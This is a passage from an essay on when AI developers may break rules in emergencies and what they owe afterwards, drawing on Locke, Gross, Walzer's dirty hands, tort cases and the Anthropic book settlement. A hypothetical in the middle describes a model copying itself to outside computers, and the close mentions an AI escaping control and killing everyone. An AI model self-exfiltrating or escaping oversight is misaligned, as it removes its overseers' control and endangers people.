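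Competition between developers makes this worse. When one developer drops a precaution to prevent a disaster, its rivals have a new reason to think that disaster is near, so they use the disaster clause as well. A clause that developers could safely share would have to be narrower, perhaps limited to dangers that someone outside the developer has confirmed. Hooker's theory can support that limit, but it leaves open who should confirm the danger.

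### Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

John Locke thought the ruler should decide when to set a law aside. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defended prerogative, a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argued that rulers need this power because lawmakers can't foresee everything and may act too slowly. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke held that if people thought a ruler was abusing this power, no judge on earth could settle the dispute, and they could rebel as a last resort.

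A company can't easily use Locke's argument, because his ruler holds the power to set rules aside in trust for the people, who can resist him if he misuses it. A frontier developer gets money from its customers and investors, but nobody has entrusted it with the public's safety.

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a more demanding version in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Officials who believe that only an illegal act will prevent a catastrophe may go ahead, but they must openly admit what they did and let the public decide whether to approve it. Legislators might pass an act of indemnity, or a jury might acquit. If the public refuses, the officials face the consequences. Gross thought this would protect the law better than stretching it to cover emergencies, because the act would remain illegal and the next official would take the same risk. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when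 he expanded the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, and then asked Congress to ratify his decisions. Congress approved his military orders that August and passed a law on habeas corpus in 1863.

The 1999 Israeli ruling left interrogators in a similar position, but without the openness that Gross requires. The public can't approve or reject "special means" if only judges and officials know what they are.

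Later approval also works badly for acts that nobody can undo. Congress could have told Lincoln to release his prisoners, but no legislature can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. The outcome may also distort the public's judgement. If a developer skips its tests and nothing goes wrong, people may praise its courage when it was merely lucky. Gross's model is most useful for AI when the act is limited and easy to reverse, such as shutting down a service without authority.

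### Review in advance

Most decisions about AI leave time to ask somebody first. The table below covers the same 1,000 occasions on which executives are tempted to break a rule, ten of which are real emergencies. Each reviewer is as reliable as the executives and makes errors independently, and the company acts only if the executives and all the reviewers agree.

| Who must agree | Real emergencies approved | Mistaken approvals | Share of approvals that are right |
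|---|---|---|---|
| The executives alone | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| The executives and one reviewer | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| The executives and two reviewers | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

The company with two reviewers, however, fails to act in nearly three of the ten real emergencies. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an act. If five judges all had to agree, the chance that at least one would wrongly refuse in a real emergency would be 41 per cent. A majority vote avoids most mistaken refusals and most mistaken decisions to act.

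These benefits depend on the reviewers' independence. A committee of employees who own shares in the company and have read the same internal memo adds much less than the table suggests. A good reviewer would have no stake in the release, could see the raw evidence and would be free to refuse. Speed matters too, but many courts already keep a judge on call at night to issue warrants, and a regulator could likewise keep a reviewer on call for AI companies. Kedmi's proposal for the attorney general was a review of this kind.

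A request to an official reviewer for an exception leaves a record that others can examine, even if the reviewer is too friendly to the company or is wrong. A federal judge found, for example, that Mississippi's regulator was wrong about xAI's turbines.

### When nobody is available to judge

In an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone, or the only available judge may be part of the danger. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky argues that force should be left to the state even then. People can live with force from a few known sources, because they can learn the rules and avoid it. They can't do this if any stranger may decide that they are a threat to humanity. A reader objected that states can be lawless too, and that the English Parliament was right to fight Charles I because he had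 broken the rules that bound him. The objection is strong in the case of a tyrant, but it gives little support to one person acting alone, because Parliament was an institution with many members who had argued with the king for years.

Some lone acts are easier to defend. Suppose an engineer discovers at night that a model is copying itself to computers outside the company. Only a director may shut the system down, and no manager answers the phone. A shutdown would cut off thousands of customers, but she should shut it down. If she is the only person who knows, there is no group whose most optimistic member might act by mistake. She still has a 10 per cent chance of error, but an error would leave customers without service for only a few hours.

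An engineer who sees an alarm that other engineers have left alone should hesitate, since they may know it is only a test. If she can't reach them, Bostrom and colleagues would have her imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and she could include the people her decision would affect. She should act only if she honestly expects a majority to agree. Most customers would probably accept a short interruption to stop a model from escaping.

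She should also do only what is needed to contain the danger, which means stopping the model but not deleting it. She should write down what she saw before she knows whether she was right, keep trying to reach someone with authority, and hand over the decision as soon as they answer. If the same thing happens a month later, the company will have had time to give the night shift proper authority, so she shouldn't have to improvise again.

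The same advice counts against a developer that wants to release an untested model because a rival is close. The developer has weeks to find a reviewer, other companies are in the same position, and it can't undo the result. A pivotal act is even harder to defend on one group's judgement, because if it works as intended, nobody will be left with the power to reverse it.

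## Dirty hands and what is owed after a justified wrong

An engineer who shuts down an escaping model at night may be right to do so, but a customer whose business was offline until morning may still ask her employer for a refund. Such complaints are harder to dismiss when the act did more than interrupt a service. Philosophers use the phrase "dirty hands" for the view that an act can be right all things considered and still wrong its victims. The "moral remainder" is what the actor owes afterwards, such as acknowledgement, compensation or acceptance of a penalty. If this view is correct, a developer that has met every condition of necessity still owes something to the people it wronged.

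### A corrupt deal and an order to torture

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, set out the problem through two politicians. The first is an honest candidate in an important election. To win, he needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local organiser who controls votes and wants school construction contracts for the next four years in return. The candidate has good reasons to hesitate. Some people support him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, and he suspects he is tempted by the benefit to his own career. Walzer thinks he should make the deal if enough depends on the election, and that his supporters should want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

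The second politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. When he goes to the colony's capital to negotiate, a bombing campaign is under way. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and often said so while running for office, but he gives the order.

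Walzer thinks the politician is right to order the prisoner's torture and is guilty afterwards. Feeling sad is not enough, because he has committed a moral crime against the prisoner, whereas a soldier in a just war may be sad about killing an enemy without having done anything wrong. The politician's willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a decent man. If his hands were dirty and he cared only about politics, Walzer writes, "he would pretend that they were clean".

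When Israeli judges considered the ticking-bomb case in 1999, they had to decide how the law should treat the interrogator. Walzer asks what the politician has done to the prisoner, which an acquittal would not settle.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer found three accounts of the guilty politician in earlier writers. The first comes from Machiavelli, who taught rulers "how not to be good". In his view, the founder of a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, and people will praise him forever if the republic thrives. Machiavelli never denied that the murder was bad, but he didn't say what the murderer should suffer for it, and presumably the murderer enjoys his glory.

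Max Weber's politician takes up violence knowing that he may lose his soul, and he suffers for it for the rest of his life. Walzer thought this self-awareness valuable but distrusted it, because a man who sets his own punishment may be a hypocrite or may enjoy being punished. An executive who tells interviewers that he loses sleep over the dangers of AI is offering a similar penance. He may well be sincere, but his lost sleep does not help the people he has put at risk.

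The third picture comes from *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about terrorists in tsarist Russia. They are willing to kill because they are prepared to die for it, and they believe nobody can reproach them once they have died. Walzer found this extreme but preferred it to the other two. In this picture, the act is a particular crime with a particular penalty, so people have to ask how bad the crime was. The penalty also ends the guilt. This is hard to apply to politicians, because usually nobody punishes an official who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, whereas the state does punish a protester who breaks the law on moral grounds.

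### How an act can be right and still wrong someone

Most analytic philosophers thought Walzer had simply contradicted himself, according to Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*. The apparent contradiction comes from three claims:

1. The politician ought, all things considered, to order the torture.
2. By ordering it, he wrongs the prisoner.
3. Nobody ought, all things considered, to do something that wrongs another person.

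Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

Absolutists reject the first claim. If torture is never permitted, the politician must look for the bombs some other way. If he fails, the people who planted them are the murderers. This position is consistent, but the residents may die as a result. Walzer thinks a leader who refuses keeps his hands clean but fails in the duties of his office. Christina Nick doubts that he can keep them clean, because letting the residents die also violates something of great moral importance.

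Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the second claim. They hold that if the torture prevents more suffering than it causes, it is right and no wrong remains. They can still think it may be good for the politician to feel guilty, even though he isn't, because people who feel guilty when they break rules will break them less often. Kai Nielsen, who called himself a weak consequentialist, likewise insisted that feeling guilty is different from being guilty.

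Walzer replied that a politician who accepts this theory, and so is convinced that he did nothing wrong, will tend to stop feeling guilty. He compared two soldiers in a firing squad where some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. Not knowing may rightly comfort a soldier who thinks the execution is just but hates killing, but it shouldn't comfort one who took part believing that the prisoner was innocent. The example shows that serious guilt normally comes with a belief that one has done wrong, but not that the belief is true, which is what the consequentialist denies.

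Other critics reject the second claim without counting consequences. They say that a duty is not violated when a weightier one overrides it. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend for lunch but misses it because he stops to help at a car accident. On this view, the friend has no real complaint, because the promise never required the man to abandon an injured person. W. D. Ross described a similar case in *The Right and the Good* (1930), but he thought that the man should feel some compunction and make it up to his friend. Someone who denies that the man did wrong can therefore still accept a small remainder.

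Defenders of dirty hands reject the third claim. Bernard Williams argued that a moral claim doesn't disappear when a stronger one outweighs it. Michael Stocker explained how it can count twice, since the politician considers the prisoner's pain when he decides what to do, and again afterwards as something he did to another person. Stephen de Wijze called what such a person should feel "tragic-remorse". Regret would be too weak, because a bystander can feel it too, and ordinary remorse would wrongly suggest that the politician had no justification. Tragic-remorse should lead him to explain himself to the people affected and repair the harm as far as he can.

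The critics seem right about the lunch, but the defenders seem right about torture. Nobody could decently tell the prisoner that he has no complaint because his pain saved hundreds of people. Most violations that AI developers might commit fall between these two cases, and how much the developer owes depends mainly on what the act did to its victims.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer later set a much higher threshold for dirty hands in war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a "supreme emergency" justified Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, although it meant deliberately killing civilians. He thought this justification lasted only while a Nazi victory seemed likely, roughly until the end of 1941, and he condemned the later raids. By 2004 he wrote that dirty hands require a threat to the survival of a whole community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's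 *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that neither of his 1973 cases involves a threat nearly that serious. Walzer has since agreed that the threshold is lower in peacetime than in war, which removes some of the inconsistency. His later view resembles threshold deontology, except that he thinks the act remains a crime even above the threshold.

C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, is a persistent critic of the idea. One of his objections is to the word "necessity", since nothing forced Britain to bomb cities. Its government had said before the war that it would not, and it could have kept to that policy. Calling the decision necessary makes it sound as if the leaders had no choice. In other work, Coady objected that Walzer lets states plead supreme emergency but has no good reason to refuse the plea to others, such as a rebel movement whose people face destruction. If any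 group that fears for its survival can make the plea, a large company could try to use it too, and the rule against killing innocent people would protect hardly anyone.

Walzer's example is also doubtful on the facts. An official British report from August 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The danger was as grave as any in modern history, but its gravity doesn't show that the bombing averted it.

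Coady also discusses an argument by Thomas Hobbes that resembles the case for racing. Hobbes wrote that a man who keeps his promises where nobody else does will "make himself a prey to others". Coady answers that the argument makes most sense for obligations that depend on agreement. A developer that promised to pause if its rivals did may no longer be bound by that promise when they go ahead. But its duty not to pollute its neighbours' air doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

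Walzer's strictest standard has to apply to the act in question. Someone who fears human extinction could say that AI as a whole meets it, and that might be true. But no community would have perished if Anthropic had paid for its books in 2021, so not paying for them didn't meet the standard.

### Politicians and companies

Walzer distinguished politicians from other entrepreneurs who "hustle, lie, intrigue" because politicians claim to act on everyone's behalf, rule over people and take risks with their safety, and use violence. A frontier developer doesn't use violence itself, but it resembles a politician more than most businesses do. Its leaders often say they are acting for humanity or democracy, and if they are wrong about safety, people who never bought their product may be hurt.

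Nobody has authorised a company to act in the public's name. Some philosophers think citizens share the guilt when a democratic leader gets dirty hands, and Nick and de Wijze describe two explanations. David Archard and Miriam Thalos treat a government's actions as ultimately its citizens' own. De Wijze argues that citizens consent implicitly, because they expect politicians to protect them even when every option involves some wrong, but he thinks the politician who gives the order bears more of the guilt.

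Neither explanation fits a company well. A novelist whose book Anthropic downloaded had no vote in the decision and did not expect the company to protect her. People who use its chatbot benefit from the downloading, but most don't know how the company got its books, and benefiting from an act is different from authorising it. The guilt therefore stays with the company and with any directors or investors who knew. A government could take on part of the guilt by openly ordering the act, because voters could then hold someone responsible.

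Profiting from an act doesn't by itself make it unjustified. Walzer's politician gains power and glory when he succeeds, and he may still have been right. But voters give him those rewards and can take them away, whereas a company gets its reward from customers and investors, who may gain from the act that wronged somebody else. Suppose the candidate who dealt with the ward boss had also taken a commission on the school contracts. He might still have been right to make the deal, but nobody should believe he regrets it until he gives the commission back.

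Walzer's politicians have also chosen their work. Walzer thought a candidate commits to his supporters that he will try to win, and should stay out of politics if he can't bear what that requires. A founder makes a similar commitment to investors. The people a shortcut would harm are not his backers, and they can fairly ask why he took a job he expected to require such shortcuts.

Stocker and de Wijze add that a person gets dirty hands only when other people's wrongdoing has created the situation. Developers often blame their rivals for their situation, but a developer that has helped speed up the race can hardly claim to be a decent actor trapped by others' wrongdoing.

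A company can have dirty hands even though it can't feel anything. Its directors can feel remorse, but remorse is the least important part of what its victims are owed. The company can admit what it did, compensate them and change its behaviour, which is what remorse should lead a person to do.

### Paying for the dock

Courts have worked out in some detail what a person owes after damaging property for a good reason. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The captain could not get a tug, and casting off would have been dangerous, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

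In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had deliberately let the dock be damaged to save the ship. The court compared the captain to a starving man, who does nothing morally wrong by taking food but should pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented, arguing that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storm damage.

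Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Vermont's highest court had held that a family could sue a dock owner for refusing to let them stay during a storm. The family had tied their boat to the private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. Together, the two decisions mean that a dock owner must let a ship stay in an emergency and that the shipowner must pay for any damage to the dock.

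The philosopher Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in 1978. In his original version of the cabin case, the hiker breaks a window, shelters for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought almost everyone would agree that the hiker owes the owner compensation, and he took this as evidence that the hiker had infringed the owner's rights, even though he was justified.

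The second step is doubtful. It may be fair for the hiker to pay simply because the emergency was his and he benefited. A consequentialist can add that a captain whose employer must pay for the dock will damage it only to save something worth more. Nobody is wronged on either account, so a duty to pay doesn't prove that dirty hands exist. The torture case is better evidence, because paying the prisoner would plainly not be enough.

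States are in a similar position to the shipowner. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's rules, a successful plea of necessity leaves open whether the state must compensate others for their losses. The state must obey the rule it broke again once the emergency ends. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate its treaty partner even if its plea had succeeded.

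### What Anthropic paid

The Bartz settlement shows that a party can pay compensation and still leave much unsaid. It is not an example of a justified wrong, because Anthropic could have bought the books and did not plead necessity when it settled.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments. That comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, the number given in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million copies, but many were duplicates or fell outside the settlement, which covers only books with a standard identification number whose owners had registered the copyright within certain time limits. An author who had never registered her copyright gets nothing, although Anthropic treated her book the same way. A settlement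 may therefore compensate only some of the people the act wronged.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

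Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that the first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, began in the week of 23 November. For a traditionally published book, the author normally keeps half. This instalment is about 70 per cent of each award, and the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, says the rest will follow the company's final payment. Anthropic brought that payment forward by going public. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that it is due within 30 days, which means before the end of December.

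Whether $3,000 is a lot depends on the comparison. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, so the authors got four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. The sum is far more than the price of a second-hand copy, which Anthropic could have scanned lawfully, but less than the $5,000 a title that a technology company reportedly agreed to pay for HarperCollins books. That company, unlike Anthropic, received permission to use the books. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider the money small compensation for a continuing threat from AI companies.

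A repentant company might offer several of the terms. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and kept the right to sue over what Anthropic's models produce.

But Anthropic did not admit in the settlement that it had acted unlawfully, nor did the authors concede that it had acted lawfully. Both sides also promised not to say that the other had brought or defended the case in bad faith. Anthropic stated that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Clauses denying liability are common in settlements, because an admission could help other people sue. Anthropic also had a strong reason to pay whether or not it thought it had wronged anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* explains that a defeat at trial could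 have bankrupted the company.

### Whether a payment is a penalty or a price

The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do something allowed, from sanctions, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. The same sum of money can be either, and people may mistake one for the other.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. In the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose for several weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. Those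 centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents kept coming late just as often for the remaining four weeks of the study.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that, before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do if they were often late, and a small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, so being late once added less than 1 per cent to the bill. If the second explanation is right, a much larger fine might have reduced lateness.

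Both explanations could apply to AI developers. Before the settlement, a company that used pirated books didn't know what it might have to pay. It now has a figure of about $3,000 a book, which might ruin a start-up but which a very large company could budget for. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers (AAP), said people should not accept piracy as "an efficiency for the infringer". She wants developers to buy licences instead.

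The settlement is less like a price than the day-care fine because Anthropic is not allowed to keep the pirated files, whereas a late parent keeps the extra time. The next company also cannot be sure of getting the same terms, since a court could award far more for each book. And a study of ten day-care centres is weak evidence about companies, whose lawyers compare penalties with profits whether or not anybody feels guilty.

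What a company does afterwards is better evidence of how it sees the payment. If it asks the owners first the next time it needs a collection of books, even though copying and paying later would be cheaper, it is treating the rule as binding. If it keeps copying without asking and sets money aside for the next settlement, it is treating the payment as a price. xAI could very easily treat the maximum penalty for an unpermitted power plant that way, because it could earn the money back with about four megawatts of its turbines.

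### Kaufmyn's sentence

Wynd Kaufmyn lost her freedom over the OpenAI blockade. She had acted in public and was willing to be punished, which makes her a little like Camus's assassins, though she hurt nobody.

Unlike them, she does not think she did anything wrong. According to ynet, she said she was not the one who should be in jail. Someone who commits civil disobedience can accept a penalty out of respect for the law while denying any guilt, whereas a person with dirty hands accepts it because she is guilty.

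Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should punish a justified act. Walzer would honour the actor for the good she did and punish her for the wrong. Neil Levy objects that people with dirty hands had no real chance to act morally, so they don't deserve blame. Tamar Meisels thinks it is wrong to punish people for doing what everyone else wanted them to do. Cristina Roadevin would offer them a special kind of forgiveness, in which the forgiver disapproves of the act but recognises the good in it.

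Levy and Meisels have a strong point if everyone knows that the act was justified. In practice a court rarely knows this, and people who expect forgiveness will decide more often that they face an emergency. Peter Digeser raised this worry about politicians, and it applies at least as well to companies. None of these arguments for leniency helps Kaufmyn much, because she could have protested on the sidewalk and few people had wanted her to lock the door.

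Her sentence does show why a fine is an awkward penalty for a company. A week in jail is equally long for rich and poor people, but a fine that would close a small firm may hardly affect a large one. For a fine to cost a company something, it has to depend on how much the company gained.

### What an honest claim would include

None of the developers in these disputes has said that it wronged people for a good reason. OpenAI maintains that its copying is lawful, xAI says it relied on a regulator's letter, and Anthropic paid without admitting wrongdoing.

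An honest claim might look like this. In the earlier example of criminals shutting down hospitals, suppose that the developer lets 40 hospitals use its new model after one week of tests instead of the promised two months. The model gets the hospitals working again but exposes the medical records of 2,000 patients. If the developer was right to help, it should still do the following:

- name the promise it broke and tell each of the 2,000 patients what happened;
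- say that it wronged them, and not merely that it regrets any inconvenience;
- publish its evidence that the danger was real and that no lawful alternative would have worked, including any evidence against its decision;
- offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit, even to patients who would have no claim in court;
- give up what it earned from the early release, such as the hospitals' fees;
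- withdraw the model when the attack is over and finish the tests;
- accept a penalty that a court or regulator sets.

The developer's lawyers would probably advise against the second step, since an admission can be used in court. Lawmakers can reduce this obstacle. In many American states, patients already can't use certain apologies by a doctor as evidence against that doctor, and a similar rule could cover a developer that promptly reports its own breach.

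Richard Bellamy thinks that democratic politicians with dirty hands should sometimes wear "clean gloves", hiding what they did so that citizens don't lose faith in democracy. But hiding a wrong also stops citizens from holding the politicians to account, and Dennis Thompson had earlier described such politicians as having doubly dirty hands. Bellamy's argument is weaker still for a company, because democracy doesn't depend on people's faith in any particular AI developer. The hospital company could delay publishing details that would help the criminals, but it would have no good reason to hide the breach from the patients.

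All of this assumes that somebody is left to receive the apology and the money. The developer can compensate 2,000 patients, and it can at least support the families if a few people die. If it lost control of an AI that then killed everyone, it couldn't make amends, so a promise to pay for the damage can't justify taking that risk. Before taking a risk that large, it would have to give people evidence and a chance to refuse.
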